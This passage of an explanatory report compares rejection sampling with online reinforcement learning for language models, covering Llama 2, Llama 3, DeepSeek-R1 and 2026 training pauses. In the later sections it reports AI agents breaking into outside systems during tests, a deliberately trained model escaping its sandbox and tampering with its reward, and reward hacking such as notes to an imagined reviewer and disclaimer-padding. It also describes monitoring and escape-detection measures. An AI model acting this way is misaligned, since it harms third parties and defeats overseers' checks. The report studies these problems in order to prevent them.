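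*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports another online remedy on the same task. A 3-billion-parameter model started from demonstrations, 10% of which were exploits. During online training, it also earned reward for answers that a second model could not distinguish from the demonstrations. It exploited the test very little and came close to the accuracy of a model trained on the true reward. The paper's explanation is that once exploits became common, the second model learned to recognise them as the trained model's answers, so they earned less reward. The method would fail if most of the demonstrations were exploits.

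People can also label some of the answers during training. Moya and colleagues use these labels to adjust each update, making correct answers more likely and accepted wrong answers less likely. In their language-model experiment, correctness had been falling while the test reward rose, and the adjustment reversed the decline. *Steering RL Training* sets a demanding standard for any such remedy: the model should exploit the reward no more, and perform no worse, than one trained on the task without the loophole.

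Human readers are slower than these checks, so in an online run they usually see an exploit after the model has begun to learn it. Suppose an exploit's share of the answers rises steadily from zero to 80% over 100 updates, and somebody reads one random answer from each batch. The reader has a 95% chance of seeing the exploit by update 26, when it appears in about 21% of answers. This catches the exploit quickly with very little reading, but the developer then has to go back to an earlier checkpoint instead of deleting examples from a file. Choosing that checkpoint is difficult because one that shows no exploits may already have a tendency to exploit, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did before GRPO began.

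## When developers have moved from rejection sampling to online training

Developers who use online training despite these difficulties seldom publish their reasons. Meta has published the fullest record, in its papers on two generations of Llama models. In 2023 it added PPO to a process built on rejection sampling, but in 2024, with a much larger model, it did not use PPO.

### Llama 2: four versions of selection, then PPO

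*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a chat model first given supervised training on 27,540 example answers written by people. Many of the team had wanted to rely on such examples and considered reinforcement learning unstable. But when they compared 180 human-written answers with the new model's own, the model's were often just as good. They then put more of their effort into having annotators compare answers, and collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches.

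Annotators compared answers from the latest model before each new round of training, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the policy changes. The comparisons also become harder as the model improves. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of held-out pairs where they had rated one answer significantly better, but on only 55% of pairs where the difference was negligible. The newsletter article *Llama 2*, from Interconnects, notes that the differences between answers shrank in later batches. Fresh comparisons therefore kept the reward model up to date, but many of the pairs it had to rank were close to the limit of what it could distinguish.

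Meta used only rejection sampling until version 4. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and the smaller models trained on the answers selected from those samples. This passed on some of the large model's abilities, but the smaller models lost the protection of training on answers selected from their own samples.

The team discovered version 3's trouble with rhyming by reading its answers. A rising average reward can hide this kind of loss. Touvron and colleagues say that reusing the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures.

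They also tracked how much picking the best sample could still gain, using the gap between the best and median scores among a prompt's samples. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 32 answers beats the median by about 2.1 on average. If training makes the answers more alike, so that the standard deviation falls to 0.4, the gap shrinks to 0.8. A higher temperature restores some of the variety. The best temperature changed during training, so the team had to readjust it. For a version that had been through several rounds, it was 1.2 to 1.3 when sampling 10 to 100 answers.

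After version 4, Meta ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced, then sampled again. Touvron and colleagues give no reason where they describe the change. There is no sign that rejection sampling had stopped working. By version 3, Meta's own reward models already scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT more than half the time for both helpfulness and safety. The team may have wanted PPO to find improvements that rejection sampling couldn't produce.

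PPO's contribution seems to have been modest. Interconnects describes its effect as "a small nudge" on the paper's chart of successive versions' win rates against ChatGPT. We can't separate PPO's effect from that of the earlier rejection sampling using the finished model's overall results. The win rate also seems to depend on the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version won more than 60% of comparisons with ChatGPT. When people judged responses to about 4,000 prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of the time and tied 31.5%, so it won 53% of the comparisons that had a winner. The two evaluations used different prompts, so the judge may not account for the whole gap.

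### What kept Llama 2's PPO stage in check

Meta combined two reward models for PPO, one for safety and one for helpfulness. An answer received its safety score if the prompt might lead to unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it received its helpfulness score. On a test set, that cut-off caught 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers below it were unsafe. An unsafe answer could therefore earn a high reward for being helpful if it scored above 0.15 for safety and nobody had marked its prompt as risky.

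The team rescaled the combined scores to a common spread and subtracted a KL penalty, which they found made training more stable and reduced reward hacking. The penalty was small, at 0.01 per nat for the two smallest models and 0.005 for the two largest. If the rescaled scores had a standard deviation of 1, moving the 70-billion-parameter policy 20 nats from its starting point would have reduced the reward by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so the penalty would have allowed substantial changes while discouraging extreme ones.

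Stopping early probably did more to limit exploitation. Results on held-out prompts determined when to end the PPO stage, which ran for 200 to 400 iterations. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so the whole stage took 18 to 37 hours, short enough to start over if something goes wrong.

Meta also had people evaluate the major versions. During each new round of annotation, annotators compared the new model's answers with the previous model's, so the team could detect a decline without a separate test. The second, more general reward model had shown no divergence from the first, but it was a limited check. It learned from public comparison data, and Meta's own reward models had learned partly from public data too, so they could have shared biases.

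By the time Meta introduced PPO, it had human evaluations, a short run that it could stop early, and a reward model trained on recent answers. Those are sensible conditions for an online run, but the paper doesn't show that the team treated them as requirements.

### Llama 3: leaving PPO out

A year later Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters, using almost 50 times as much pre-training computation as it had for the largest Llama 2 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the company chose supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO over more complex reinforcement learning algorithms because these tend to be "less stable and harder to scale". As part of the same effort to keep the project manageable, Meta chose a standard network architecture instead of a mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each token.

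In each round, the current model generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and the one the reward model scored highest was used for supervised training. DPO then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, with a frozen reference model as the baseline. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computation at this scale and performed better, especially at following instructions.

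Meta gives engineering and performance as its reasons for the decision. It doesn't cite reduced reward hacking, so its stated reasons don't support the view that selection is safer. The selection step was mild, since the KL divergence from the sampling policy is at most 1.4 nats for the best of 10 answers and 2.4 for the best of 30. DPO has no such cap, because it can keep widening the log-probability gap between the two answers in a pair throughout training.

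Llama 3's recipe also kept two of the features that defenders of online training value. DPO learns from worse answers as well as better ones, and the model trained in several rounds. In later experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO with occasional refreshes came close to fully online training, which suggests that Meta may have lost little by not updating continually. The finished model performed about as well as the leading models of the time, scoring 73.8% on a competition mathematics benchmark, for example, compared with 76.6% for GPT-4o and 71.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores show that a developer could build a competitive model without PPO in 2024. They don't show how much better PPO might have made it, because much of the model's ability comes from pre-training.

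### DeepSeek-R1: online training before selection

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reversed the order by using online training before rejection sampling. It published its paper *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a base model, with no supervised examples beforehand. The rewards came from rules that checked whether a final answer was correct, whether a program passed its tests and whether the answer used the required format.

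DeepSeek said it did not use a learned reward model for this stage because a policy might exploit the model during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the model would take more resources and complicate the process. Of the developers discussed here, DeepSeek most directly connects the risk of exploitation to the choice of training method, but it responded by changing the reward and kept the online training.

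For R1 itself, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then ran GRPO. It used rejection sampling on the resulting model to collect about 600,000 reasoning examples, discarding answers that mixed languages or were hard to read. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions, retrained the base model on the whole set, and then ran a second stage of online training.

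Here the developers filtered answers from the model trained online and used them to fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model. This gives developers another chance to inspect the answers, but it lacks the protection of sampling from a model that has never trained on a reward. If the first GRPO stage had taught the model to game its tests, many of the sampled programs would have done so, and a filter using the same tests would have kept them.

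DeepSeek used learned reward models in the second online stage because that stage had to improve open-ended answers, which no rule could score. It confined these models to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on preference scores could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore did most of the optimisation against rewards that are hard to exploit, then used the more vulnerable ones briefly at the end. Other developers could copy this order more easily than the 400-step figure, which depends on DeepSeek's model, batch size and reward model.

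### The pauses of 2026

By 2026, developers were using online reinforcement learning to train agents that write and run code. These agents can do damage during training or testing, before anyone releases them. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI used the pause to make its research systems more secure and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller training runs and tests. According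 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on August 28, after the company set new safety and security requirements for it.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An environment here is a task, the tools the model may use and the program that scores it. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it built a classifier to detect escape attempts and adapted it so that training wouldn't teach the model to evade detection. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review.

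Anthropic had already interrupted its training twice that year over flawed rewards. In February, the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to pile up disclaimers to increase a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't relearn the habits.

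In April the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were creating new ones faster than they could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks, and put them back only after repairs. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

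To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew models could exploit. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of the company's released models. This is evidence that a high concentration of exploitable rewards is dangerous, though an ordinary training run would contain a much smaller proportion of flawed environments.

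### Why selection would not have replaced the paused runs

None of the three posts about these pauses mentions rejection sampling as a substitute for the runs that the companies stopped. The companies don't explain why, but the reason may be that rejection sampling wouldn't prevent incidents like these. An agent has to act to produce a sample. If it breaks into another company's computers while attempting a task, a filter can keep that attempt out of the training data, but only after the break-in has happened.

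After the Hugging Face incident, before pausing any training, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from generating answers in its research clusters whenever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Rejection sampling for agents needs that kind of generation, so it would have had to stop too. Rejection sampling and online training also use the same environments to score results, so any exploitable rewards would have affected both.

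Rejection sampling might still reduce how much a model learns from a flawed environment before someone notices the flaw. Anthropic lost three days of training in February, and a team training in rounds could have checked a smaller change after each one. But no company has reported comparing rejection sampling with online training on the environments involved.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI describes meeting the standard of safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power as a long-term aim. The accompanying guidelines, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, include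 cleaning the training data, penalising attempts to exploit a test, and automatically pausing a run when a serious alert goes off. They also recommend hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders, so that the model has no incentive to disguise what it is doing.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also recommends training frontier models without live internet access.

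### Conditions that recur

None of these developers says it started online training because selection had stopped producing improvements, though that would be a sensible reason. Meta moved to PPO while its results were still improving. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero online from the start, so it had no selection stage that could plateau. The experiments described earlier support waiting for a plateau more than the developers' accounts do.

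Reward quality is a much better supported condition for the move. DeepSeek used rules where it could and limited its use of learned scores. Meta kept updating its reward models with new comparisons. Anthropic required every repaired environment to pass a new review before it could return to training. These approaches suit different tasks, but all three developers treated an exploitable reward as a problem to deal with before or during training, whichever algorithm used it.

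Each company also looked at something other than the reward. At Meta, people judged the answers directly and noticed the problem with rhyming. Anthropic found the notes to an imaginary reviewer because it was watching for undesirable behaviour. OpenAI now tests whether a model will attack nearby security systems when it can't complete a task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour partly to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning. The company designed the test after the Hugging Face incident, so the results are better evidence about that kind of misconduct than about others.

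Monitoring matters more for agents than it did for Llama 2, which only produced text. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. Simple classifiers examine every token the model generates, and more expensive automated investigators look into anything suspicious. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is of the most serious kind and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. Responding within an hour is quick enough to limit the spread of a habit through training, but a fast agent could do considerable harm in that time.

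This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the generation it covers. A run that spends $10 million generating answers would need about $2 million more for monitoring. Rejection sampling with an agent would need much the same protection, so the extra cost is not a strong reason to choose one method over the other.

Human judgements can be a larger expense. Estimates in Interconnects for the cost of Llama 2's comparisons range from $8 million to $25 million, which would be about $6 to $18 each. A developer with a learned reward has to keep buying new comparisons as the model changes, whether through rejection sampling or PPO. Computing requirements can also favour the simpler method, as they did for Llama 3, where DPO needed less computation than PPO.

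Neither Meta nor DeepSeek publishes a threshold for moving from rejection sampling to online training, such as a minimum accuracy for the reward model or a maximum rate of exploits. OpenAI's published "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity affected its training in 2026, but it determines which safeguards a model needs, not which algorithm should train it. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

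### A worked decision

Suppose a developer has run four rounds of best-of-16 on a chat model. People compared each new version with the previous one 1,000 times and preferred the new one 58%, 55%, 52% and 50.5% of the time, while the proxy reward rose in every round. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the fourth round may not have improved the model.

Before trying PPO, the developer needs to know why progress has stopped. People can test this by comparing the answer the reward model scores highest out of 16 from the current model with an ordinary answer from the same model. If they have no preference, the reward model can no longer pick out better answers, and PPO would mostly amplify its mistakes. The money would be better spent on new comparisons, 20,000 of which would cost $200,000 at $10 each. If people prefer the selected answers 60% of the time, the reward model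 can still pick out better answers, but supervised training isn't teaching the model to produce them. An online run might make better use of the reward model's scores.

Suppose the test comes out at 60%. The developer estimates that PPO has a 70% chance of improving the win rate by four points without a serious exploit, and a 30% chance of producing one. If reviewers catch the exploit, the developer discards the run and gains nothing. If they miss it, the released model does as much harm as a 15-point loss. Another round of selection has a 94% chance of gaining half a point and a 6% chance of producing an exploit, with the same consequences.

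If reviewers catch a share c of the exploits, the expected gain from PPO is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × (1 − c) × 15, and the expected gain from selection is 0.94 × 0.5 − 0.06 × (1 − c) × 15. Keeping the current model has a gain of zero, with no risk.

| Share of exploits caught | PPO | Another round of selection | Keep the current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.70 | −0.43 | 0 |
| One third | −0.20 | −0.13 | 0 |
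| Two thirds | +1.30 | +0.17 | 0 |
| 90% | +2.35 | +0.38 | 0 |

With these numbers, PPO is the best choice if reviewers catch more than 38% of exploits, and keeping the current model is best below that. Another round of selection is never the best option, because after a plateau it offers too little improvement to justify its risk, even though that risk is smaller than PPO's. In the first round, when selection could gain eight points, the same calculation would have easily favoured it.

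The developer can plant known exploits to estimate what share of exploits the reviewers would catch. If a colleague hides 20 among ordinary answers and the reviewers find 13, the true catch rate is probably between 43% and 82%. Even 43% is enough to justify PPO here.

That catch rate would be too low for a model that could do more harm. If the model were an agent with access to customers' computers, and a missed exploit did four times as much damage, PPO would be worthwhile only if reviewers caught at least 84% of exploits. The developer would need better monitoring, or a reward that is harder to exploit, before starting the run. The planted examples probably also overstate how well reviewers catch exploits, because people can plant only exploits they have already thought of.
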